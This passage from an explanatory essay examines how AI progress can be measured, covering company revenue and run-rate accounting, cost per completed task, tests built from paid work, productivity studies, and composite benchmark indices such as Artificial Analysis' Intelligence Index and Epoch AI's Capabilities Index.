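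Share prices reflect expected profits, so they are closer to forecasts than to measurements. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the largest public offering ever. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the shares at one point fell below their listing price and then rallied to 45% above it. The company's models are unlikely to have changed that much in the meantime.

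### Run rates and two ways to count a sale

AI companies often announce a run rate instead of revenue. This is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above its revenue so far. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. By May 2026 its run rate had passed $47 billion. In August, *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported a figure above $65 billion, while the latest full quarter's revenue multiplied by four was $46 billion.

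There is no standard method for calculating a run rate. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. A company can also project from a very short period. In *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, Gupta quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company's advertising business reached a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday. That corresponds to about $8 million of advertising in a single day, on one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Friar said she didn't want to oversell a one-day figure.

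Sales through cloud companies create a larger discrepancy. When a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, according to an accounting professor cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

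In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Investors had received that figure so they could compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. By OpenAI's usual method, its annualised revenue was $50 billion.

Raising OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by the same proportion gives about $14 billion, against Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic earned more by either method, but its lead shrinks from 70% to about 20%. As with transistor counts, a trend within one company is reliable if the company sticks to one method, but comparisons between companies are reliable only after the figures have been adjusted.

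### Why revenue is not capability

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and better technology often lowers the price. Suppose a company charges $1 per task and its customers buy a million tasks a year. Better methods then let it charge 10 cents, and customers buy 20 million tasks. They get 20 times as much work done, but the company's revenue only doubles, from $1 million to $2 million.

The result depends on how customers respond to the lower price.

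| Growth in use after a tenfold price cut | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 5x | Halves |
| 10x | Stays the same |
| 20x | Doubles |
| 100x | Grows tenfold |

The technology improved by the same amount in every row. The last two rows resemble the Jevons paradox, in which people consume more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently.

Anthropic, for example, told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan reports. Adding that back raises quarterly growth from 47% to about 52%. This assumes that customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, which is unlikely, so the exact loss is unknown.

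Subscriptions further weaken the link between revenue and use, because customers pay the same fee for light or heavy use. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it mistakenly discounted the usage of two versions for most subscribers. According to Gupta, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on one version and 25% faster on the other after the correction. Reaching a limit 40% faster means getting about 29% less use for the same fee, yet subscription revenue could have stayed the same throughout.

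Customers may also not be paying the full cost. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Operating costs include research on future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each sale. But if investors are subsidising the price, customers would buy less at a price that covered the cost.

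### Competition moves revenue too

A company's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals' models, much as an Elo rating depends on the other players. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

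OpenAI's sales surged after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then stalled. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, and blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. A forecaster who measured AI progress by OpenAI's revenue would conclude that there had been none for two months, although the company had released a new model during that time.

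Competition can also turn small differences in ability into large differences in income. The essay on y-axes uses football as an example. The best players can earn many times more over their lifetimes than their colleagues, even though Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder. If AI customers mostly buy the best model available, a slightly better model could earn far more than its nearest rival.

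Adding up the revenue of all companies would remove the effect of customers switching between them. Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $18 billion in the second quarter and $27 billion in the third, a rise of 48%. This total still mixes two accounting methods. It also leaves out companies such as Google and Microsoft, which sell AI as part of larger products, so outsiders can't easily tell how much customers pay for the AI.

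A few large buyers can change even total revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or more than $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Some of them could switch to another supplier.

### Counting users

Another way to measure AI's economic value is to count the people and firms that use it. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of weekly users could double fewer than three more times before it included everyone in the world, so it fails the test of long range.

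The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of firms about their use of AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. It then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share of firms answering yes jumped from around 10% to around 17%, mostly because of the new wording. A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the effect of the new wording for growth in AI use, but keeping them separate leaves only a short record of each.

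The share of firms using AI also doesn't measure how much each firm uses it. A shop whose owner drafts one email a week with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that uses AI in every department. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which suggests that its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A survey of whether firms use AI would have counted those customers the same way both times.

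### The price of a completed task

If falling prices hide progress in revenue, a forecaster could track the prices themselves. Developers usually charge by the token, but customers want finished work. If a customer can tell when an attempt has failed and tries again until one succeeds, the average cost of a completed task is

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

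Newer models often think for longer, so this cost can rise while the price per token falls. The table compares two imaginary models.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Success rate | 40% | 80% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Cost if a person also spends $2 checking each attempt | $5.50 | $3.13 |

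The price per token halved, the model's cost per completed task rose by 25%, and the customer's total cost fell by 43%. All three are reasonable measures of how the price of AI changed. The last is closest to what an employer cares about, but it depends on what the employer pays people to check the work.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) used past prices and benchmark results to estimate how fast the cost of a fixed capability fell. The price of reaching a given score dropped about five- to tenfold a year, but running the newest models on the benchmarks became more expensive because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. Someone who always buys the best model may therefore see prices rise even as the price of last year's capability falls sharply.

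### The index-number problem

Customers pay AI companies for many kinds of task, and the prices of these tasks fall at different speeds. To summarise the prices in one number, an economist has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

| | Price in year 1 | Tasks in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Tasks in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | $1 | 900 | $0.10 | 2,000 |
| Program repairs | $10 | 10 | $5 | 200 |

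Total spending rises from $1,000 in year 1 to $1,200 in year 2. The tasks customers bought in year 1 would cost $140 at year 2's prices, so prices fell about sevenfold for that basket. The tasks they bought in year 2 would have cost $4,000 at year 1's prices, so prices fell about 3.3-fold for that basket.

The choice of basket also changes the measured growth in AI use. Dividing the growth in spending by the change in prices gives 8.6x with the first basket and 4x with the second. Economists call this dependence on the basket the index-number problem. A common compromise is the geometric mean of the two results, here 5.9x, but that choice is a convention.

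The problem gets worse when AI learns to do something new. If no model could repair programs in year 1, program repair had no price that year, so the second basket has no year 1 cost to compare with. Economists can try to estimate the price at which nobody would have bought the service, but they have no sales from that year to base it on. Effective compute has a similar problem with results that an old method could never reach.

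In 1996 the economist William Nordhaus showed how much the choice of unit can matter. He calculated the price of light itself, per lumen-hour, from candles through gas and kerosene to electric bulbs. Conventional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly 1,000. They tracked the prices of candles, gas and electricity, but missed most of the gain when people moved from one source of light to the next.

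Price per token resembles the price of candles, and price per completed task is closer to the price of light. But Nordhaus could compare a candle with a bulb because a lumen-hour is the same from either source. Useful work has no such unit, so applying his method to AI would first require the metric that forecasters are looking for.

### Tests built from paid work

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test meant to measure how much paid work AI can do. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on 47.6% of tasks. By December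 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including video animation, architecture and game development. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

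The two tests came out a month apart, so progress between them can't explain the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. Most of it comes from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks are shorter, come with clear instructions and mostly end in a document or a set of slides. Many freelance projects require several kinds of file that have to work together, and one broken file can make the project useless to the client. In the autumn of 2025, one test result could fairly be summarized as "AI can do half of professional work" and the other as "AI can do almost no freelance work."

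Both scores are percentages, so they saturate like other benchmark scores. The Remote Labor Index also reports a monetary measure called autoflation, which is how much the cost of completing the whole set of projects falls when clients use AI wherever its work is good enough. If AI could do a tenth of the projects by value for almost nothing, the cost would fall by about 10%.

This makes the score a price index with a fixed basket, valued at the prices people charged, so its result depends on which prices it uses (the index-number problem). Suppose a freelancer earned $200 for a translation that AI can now do for 50 cents. AI's translation is worth $200 at the old price and 50 cents at the new one. As AI gets better at a kind of work, the market price of that work is likely to fall, so the value of what AI can do may grow at the old human prices while it shrinks at market prices.

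### Whether people get more done

Productivity studies directly measure how AI affects people's work. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it, The Star reports. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the real effect was now probably a speedup of about 20%.

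The trial shows that people's own estimates of the time they save are unreliable, which weakens surveys that ask for them. In the follow-up, some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, leaving them out makes the measured speedup too small. Randomised trials may therefore become harder to run as AI gets better.

The result also depends on which stage of the work researchers measure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by much more than the number of software releases. Besides writing code, someone has to decide what to build, test the product and persuade people to use it, and each of these steps can hold up the rest.

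The essay on y-axes suggests that measured gains may also be small because engineers took the first benefits as more pleasant work rather than extra output, which it calls "shadow productivity". A developer who finishes the same work with less effort is better off, but a study that counts only finished tasks records no gain.

Anthropic both makes and heavily uses AI. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was more than $6.6 million per employee, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. The increase does not measure how much more productive AI made the staff, because much of what customers pay for is computing power. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.9 billion, or 55% of its revenue.

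### Why value arrives later than capability

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers had been improving rapidly for decades, but US productivity growth was slow and picked up only in the mid-1990s. A forecaster in 1987 who judged computers by their effect on national output would have missed most of their progress.

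Part of the delay comes from the other investments a new technology needs. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same layout. The big gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. AI may need similar changes. The essay on y-axes points out that existing models may already have been good enough to transform programming before products and habits caught up.

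*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how adopting a new technology can distort productivity statistics. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. The firm produces less, and the national accounts mostly ignore the new procedures and skills those ten create, so measured productivity falls. Later the firm produces more with the same staff, and measured productivity rises sharply. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a letter J. The early figures understate the technology's benefit, and the later ones can overstate it.

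Even after firms adapt, tasks that AI can't do limit the gain. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do half of it instantly. The worker can then do twice as much in the same time. If the AI becomes a thousand times better at the same half, the job still takes the worker five hours. Economic value would stay flat until AI could do part of the other half.

Many of AI's benefits also never appear in revenue. More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so apart from some advertising, their use adds nothing to OpenAI's sales. Paying customers also get more value than they pay for. Someone who would have paid $50 for a $20 subscription gains $30 that no company records. In a 2004 study, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations. If AI is similar, its revenue is a small part of its value, and that part could shrink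 as competition lowers prices.

### Revenue as an anchor for forecasts

Forecasters can still use known revenue to constrain their forecasts, as the AI Futures Project and others do. An AI able to do a large share of all paid work should eventually earn a very large sum, so forecasters can estimate when revenue would reach that level. They can then use that date to check dates derived from time horizons or other measures of capability.

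Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. When it would reach $1 trillion a year depends heavily on the growth rate, so the table shows the result for three rates.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Reaches $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13x | Anthropic's growth over the past year | Early 2028 |
| 4.6x | Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026, continued for a year | Late 2028 |
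| 3x | OpenAI's growth over the past year | Late 2029 |

The highest rate also shows why the trend can't be extrapolated far. At 13-fold growth a year, Anthropic's revenue would exceed world economic output, roughly $110 trillion a year, by about the end of 2029. Growth has to slow before then, but past revenue doesn't show when.

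## How do composite indices turn many tests into one number?

A benchmark saturates within a few years, a time horizon covers mostly software work, and revenue depends on prices and rivals as well as capability. Composite indices combine the results of many tests into one number that covers more kinds of work and takes longer to saturate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, takes a weighted average of test scores. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each test is.

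### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects that run over several weeks |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across simulated apps |
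| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks through a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific tasks through the command line |
| | CritPt v2 | 10% | Problems whose answer is a number, formula or program |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Open questions, with a penalty for invented answers |
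| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge |

A composite index can be a simple average of category scores. In an example from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the model Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The average of the four is 26.05, and Artificial Analysis lists the model at 26.0.

An average needs every test on the same scale. AA-Briefcase is awkward because graders partly compare pairs of answers, which produces an Elo rating with no maximum. Artificial Analysis converts the rating R into a score:

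score = (R − 500) / 2,000

Artificial Analysis counts any value below 0 as 0 and any value above 1 as 1. The rating scale sets GPT-5.5 (medium effort) at 1,000, which gives that model a test score of 25%. Another 100 Elo points would add 5 percentage points to its test score and 0.75 points to its index value. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later don't change that model's index value.

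### Weights and versions can change the order

A weighted average depends on its weights, just as a price index depends on its basket. Suppose two models take two tests.

| | First test | Second test | Average with equal weights | Average if the second test counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 56.7 |
| Model B | 70 | 55 | 62.5 | 60 |

Model A leads with equal weights, and model B leads once the second test has more than about 57% of the weight. Economists can weight a price index by what people spend. Nobody has an equivalent record of how much each test should matter, so giving each category a quarter of the total is a convention.

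Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as models master them, and each new version changes the scores. The top score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. A smaller update in August 2026, version 4.1.1, mostly changed the AI models that grade the answers, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point.

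Versions 4.2 and 4.3 included some of the changes planned for version 5. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its Terminal-Bench tasks with harder ones and a test of banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA. The table compares five models before and after both updates.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
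| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fourth of the five on the older version and joint first on the newer one. It lost fewer points than the others partly because it does well on the new tests. On the harder Terminal-Bench, for example, it scored 59.1% to Fable 5.1's 52.0%. That test makes up 10% of the index, so the gap is worth 0.7 index points.

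OpenAI's model scores 57 on version 5. A chart that joined the three versions would show its score falling from 61 to 53 and then rising to 57, although only the index had changed. To draw a valid trend, Artificial Analysis has to run the new tests on the old models too, if their developers still offer them. Very old models would add little, because they would score close to zero on nearly every test.

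### Linking tests through the models that took both

Epoch AI doesn't need every model to take every test. Its *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025 used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every benchmark.

Schools have a similar problem when students take exams of different difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) solves it by using the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to single questions. The log-odds of the expected score equal the benchmark's slope times the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score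 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index: WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore better distinguishes models of similar capability, while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

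The method can compare models that never took the same test. For example, suppose model P took only an old test, model R took only a new one, and model Q took both. For simplicity, assume that both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | |
| Model Q | 88% | 27% |
| Model R | | 73% |

If we set P's capability at 0, the old test's difficulty must also be 0, because P scored 50%. Q's 88% on the old test corresponds to log-odds of 2, so Q's capability is 2. Q's 27% on the new test corresponds to log-odds of −1, so the new test's difficulty is 3. R's 73% on the new test corresponds to log-odds of 1, so R's capability is 4. The formula then predicts that R would score 98% on the old test and P about 5% on the new one.

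A weighted average can also mislead when models take different tests. In the example, a model that scored 95% on the old test and one that scored 50% on the new test would both have a capability of about 3, but averaging each model's scores would put the first far ahead.

But R's position depends on Q's score. If Q had scored 38% on the new test instead of 27%, the new test's difficulty would be 2.5 and R's capability would be 3.5, even though R's score had not changed. A reliable link therefore needs many models that took both tests, and those models should have middling scores on each.

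The data linking two tests are sometimes weak. In a 2025 Epoch AI table, only five model versions have scores on both GSM8K, the school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, the competition test. All five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second, so neither test separated them well. The index's estimate of the difficulty gap between these two tests presumably comes mostly from tests of intermediate difficulty.

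Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that make the expected scores match the real ones. The original version gave one best value for each. The current one uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values as well, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise over time reflects the models' scores rather than an assumption built into the method.

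The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on a common scale. The *Rosetta Stone* paper warns that the method probably overestimates their difficulty because most models score near zero on them. Different versions of the index are also hard to combine when their benchmarks share few results. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own use and added many internal benchmarks. Few results connect these to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the published index.

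### Pinning the scale

The formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to choose where the scale sits and how large its units are before it can publish numbers.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so a difference of 0.84 on its scale equals 20 index points, or about 23.8 points per unit. The table converts the paper's values at that rate and compares them with the index values Epoch AI published in 2025.

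| Model | Paper's scale | Converted | Published index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 136.5 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 150.0 | 149.6 |

The two sets of values mostly agree to within a point, but o3's two values differ by more than two points. Epoch AI calculated the sets from different collections of scores. It recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody tests it again. By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 benchmarks.

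The two pinned models have no uncertainty by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them, not its absolute capability.

### How well the index predicts other results

If the index measures something real, it should predict results that Epoch AI did not use to build it. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tests this with METR's time horizons. Epoch AI took the models that METR had measured, fitted a line through about 60% of them, and used it to predict the horizons of the rest:

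time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Here C is the capability on the paper's scale. The R² on the remaining models was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The formula gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, while the METR estimates that Lee lists are 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours. These matches are weaker evidence than the R², since the line may have been fitted to some of these models.

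The formula implies that the horizon doubles about every 4.5 index points, close to the five-point rule of thumb that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

Most single benchmarks predicted the horizons less well. Only 18 of the 38 had enough data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means always guessing the average would have worked better. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high value is much more likely to occur by chance.

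Epoch AI also compared the scores predicted by the index with the models' actual benchmark scores. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This comparison is less demanding than the one with time horizons, because the same scores went into the index. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark with images.

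### What a common scale adds

The index lets forecasters compare models that are too far apart for any single test to measure both well. GSM8K is too easy for GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard for LLaMA-13B, but on the index LLaMA-13B scores about 101 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as people write harder tests and enough models take both the old and the new ones.

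When Epoch AI launched the index, it left out models from before 2023 because it had too few results for them. It said the method would allow it to add them later.

A combined scale also covers more kinds of work than METR's horizons, which suits forecasters tracking general AI progress. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics tests as Epoch AI would expect from a model that scores 160 overall.

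Artificial Analysis tests every model itself under the same conditions. Epoch AI runs some tests and collects other results from benchmark makers and model developers, which gives it far more data but lets developers choose which scores to report. Epoch AI says its own tests and independent rankings reduce this bias, because their results appear whether or not they favor the developer. It leaves out Elo-style rankings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

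Neither method removes the need to choose tests. The *Rosetta Stone* paper points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, even though the questions were the same.

### An index for the whole field

The *Aggregate State of the Art* (ASOTA) index of Douglas and Verstyuk covers many more tests, but it measures the progress of AI research as a whole instead of scoring individual models. It uses 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as English-to-German translation on a standard set of texts.

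Douglas and Verstyuk built their index much as financial firms build a stock-market index such as the S&P 500. It starts at 1 in 2009 and rises when a new model improves on the best result for a test, with more weight given to tests that have more contributions. It also rises when researchers introduce new tests, so it can keep growing after the old ones saturate.

This makes ASOTA a long record of research activity as well as model ability. A year in which researchers published many new tests could raise the index even if the best models improved no faster than before. The index also can't rank two models or predict how one will score on a test, because it doesn't assign a value to individual models.

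## Do composite indices supply the missing unit?

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) could serve as a unit of AI progress, as the transistor did for chips, if it stood for the same amount of capability at every level of the scale. For that to be true, AI models must differ mainly along one dimension, so that a single number can describe them, and the distances along that dimension must reflect the models rather than the statistician's choices. The evidence for the first condition is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

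### Scores on different tests rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and gives a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation is only a little higher for benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, than for benchmarks from different categories (0.79 versus 0.68).

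Principal component analysis shows how much of this variation a single number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what is left. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied it to the scores behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive, so a model that ranks high on it tends to do better on everything. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce.

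Other papers, including *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (2026), used fewer tests and found an even more dominant first factor.

| Source | Data | Share of variation in the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
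| *One Capability or Many?* | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |

Epoch AI's figure is probably lower because its collection is more varied and includes tests of vision and computer use. The 90% result has an exception in the same paper, where scores on HumanEval, a coding test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

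*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one factor might dominate because language models all start by learning to predict internet text, and this shared skill may outweigh everything they learn later. But a factor analysis can find only the abilities that its tests cover. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, this is why one team found three factors in language models and another found only one.

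### Different indices give a similar order

If several indices measure the same thing, they should rank models alike. Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to score the capability of their 20 models, then compared it with six other measures, including the ECI and Arena's ratings. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 for Arena to 0.97 for GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and for Artificial Analysis' own coding index.

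This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Coding tests are already part of the Intelligence Index, so the two Artificial Analysis scores were bound to agree. The models also ranged widely, from the small Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 12 on the index, to GPT-5.4, which scored 57. Release date, another of the six measures, also had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the index, so almost any score that has improved over time would pass this check.

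Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a quirk specific to that test, and the quirks have a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the two tests have a correlation of 0.80. Among only the leading models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.26. An index can therefore track several years of progress well without reliably showing which company leads this month.

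Even indices that agree on direction have no common unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the ECI to measure how far the AI models in 18,574 academic papers trail the best ones. Two of its main results keep their sign when it uses Arena's ratings or the Artificial Analysis index instead. One part of the analysis also defines a large gap as 12 ECI points. To convert this cutoff, the paper had to find the value at the same percentile of its collection on each of the other scales, which gave 94.7 Arena points and 5.0 Artificial Analysis points. Those equivalences apply to that collection of papers, not to AI models in general.

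### The curve sets the size of a step

Statisticians call the curve that relates capability to scores the link function, and the ECI uses a logistic curve. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, Epoch AI also tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. The two fitted the data about equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line, but they give different sizes for the same improvement. The table shows this for one benchmark, with the step from 50% to 73% set to one unit on both.

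| Rise in score | Size with the logistic curve | Size with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 95% to 98% | 1 | 0.13 |

The disagreement is largest near the top of a test, but it matters less for an index that combines many tests, because a typical model has middling scores on some of them, where the logistic curve is nearly straight. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls this form of the objection relatively minor. If you replace every model's ECI value with its rank, the ranks correlate at about 0.97 with the original values, so the chart looks much the same. That is reassuring about the general picture, but it also means the chart's appearance is poor evidence for the distances between models, since ranks contain no distances.

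The more serious assumption is that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, which the statistician may only shift or stretch. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Someone could renumber them 2, 4 and 8, then redraw each benchmark's curve on the new axis so that every expected score stays the same. No benchmark result could show which numbering is right. Only the requirement that the curves be logistic rules out the second numbering. Methods such as Mokken scaling drop that requirement, but they can only rank the models.

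Psychologists have argued about this for decades. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, holds that measuring a trait involves two tasks. Researchers must first show that the trait is a quantity, meaning that its differences add up as lengths do, and only then can they build an instrument to measure it. Anyone can check that lengths add by laying two rods end to end. Michell argued that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, mostly skipped the first task and relied on statistical models that assume the trait is a quantity. For example, the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve, not because anyone has compared the two differences in intelligence.

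Michell also noticed that item response theory, the method behind the ECI, derives the distances between scores from inconsistency in the answers. If ten questions had perfectly sharp thresholds, a model would always pass a question when it was able enough and always fail it otherwise. A model that passed nine questions would be better than one that passed eight, but nothing would show how much better. The distances would therefore disappear if the tests were perfect.

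The essay on y-axes replies that a question a model answers correctly 70% of the time is more informative than a sharp question, because it gives a probability instead of only a yes or no. This holds if the inconsistency reflects the model's ability, but not if it comes from faulty marking or other noise, which benchmarks certainly contain.

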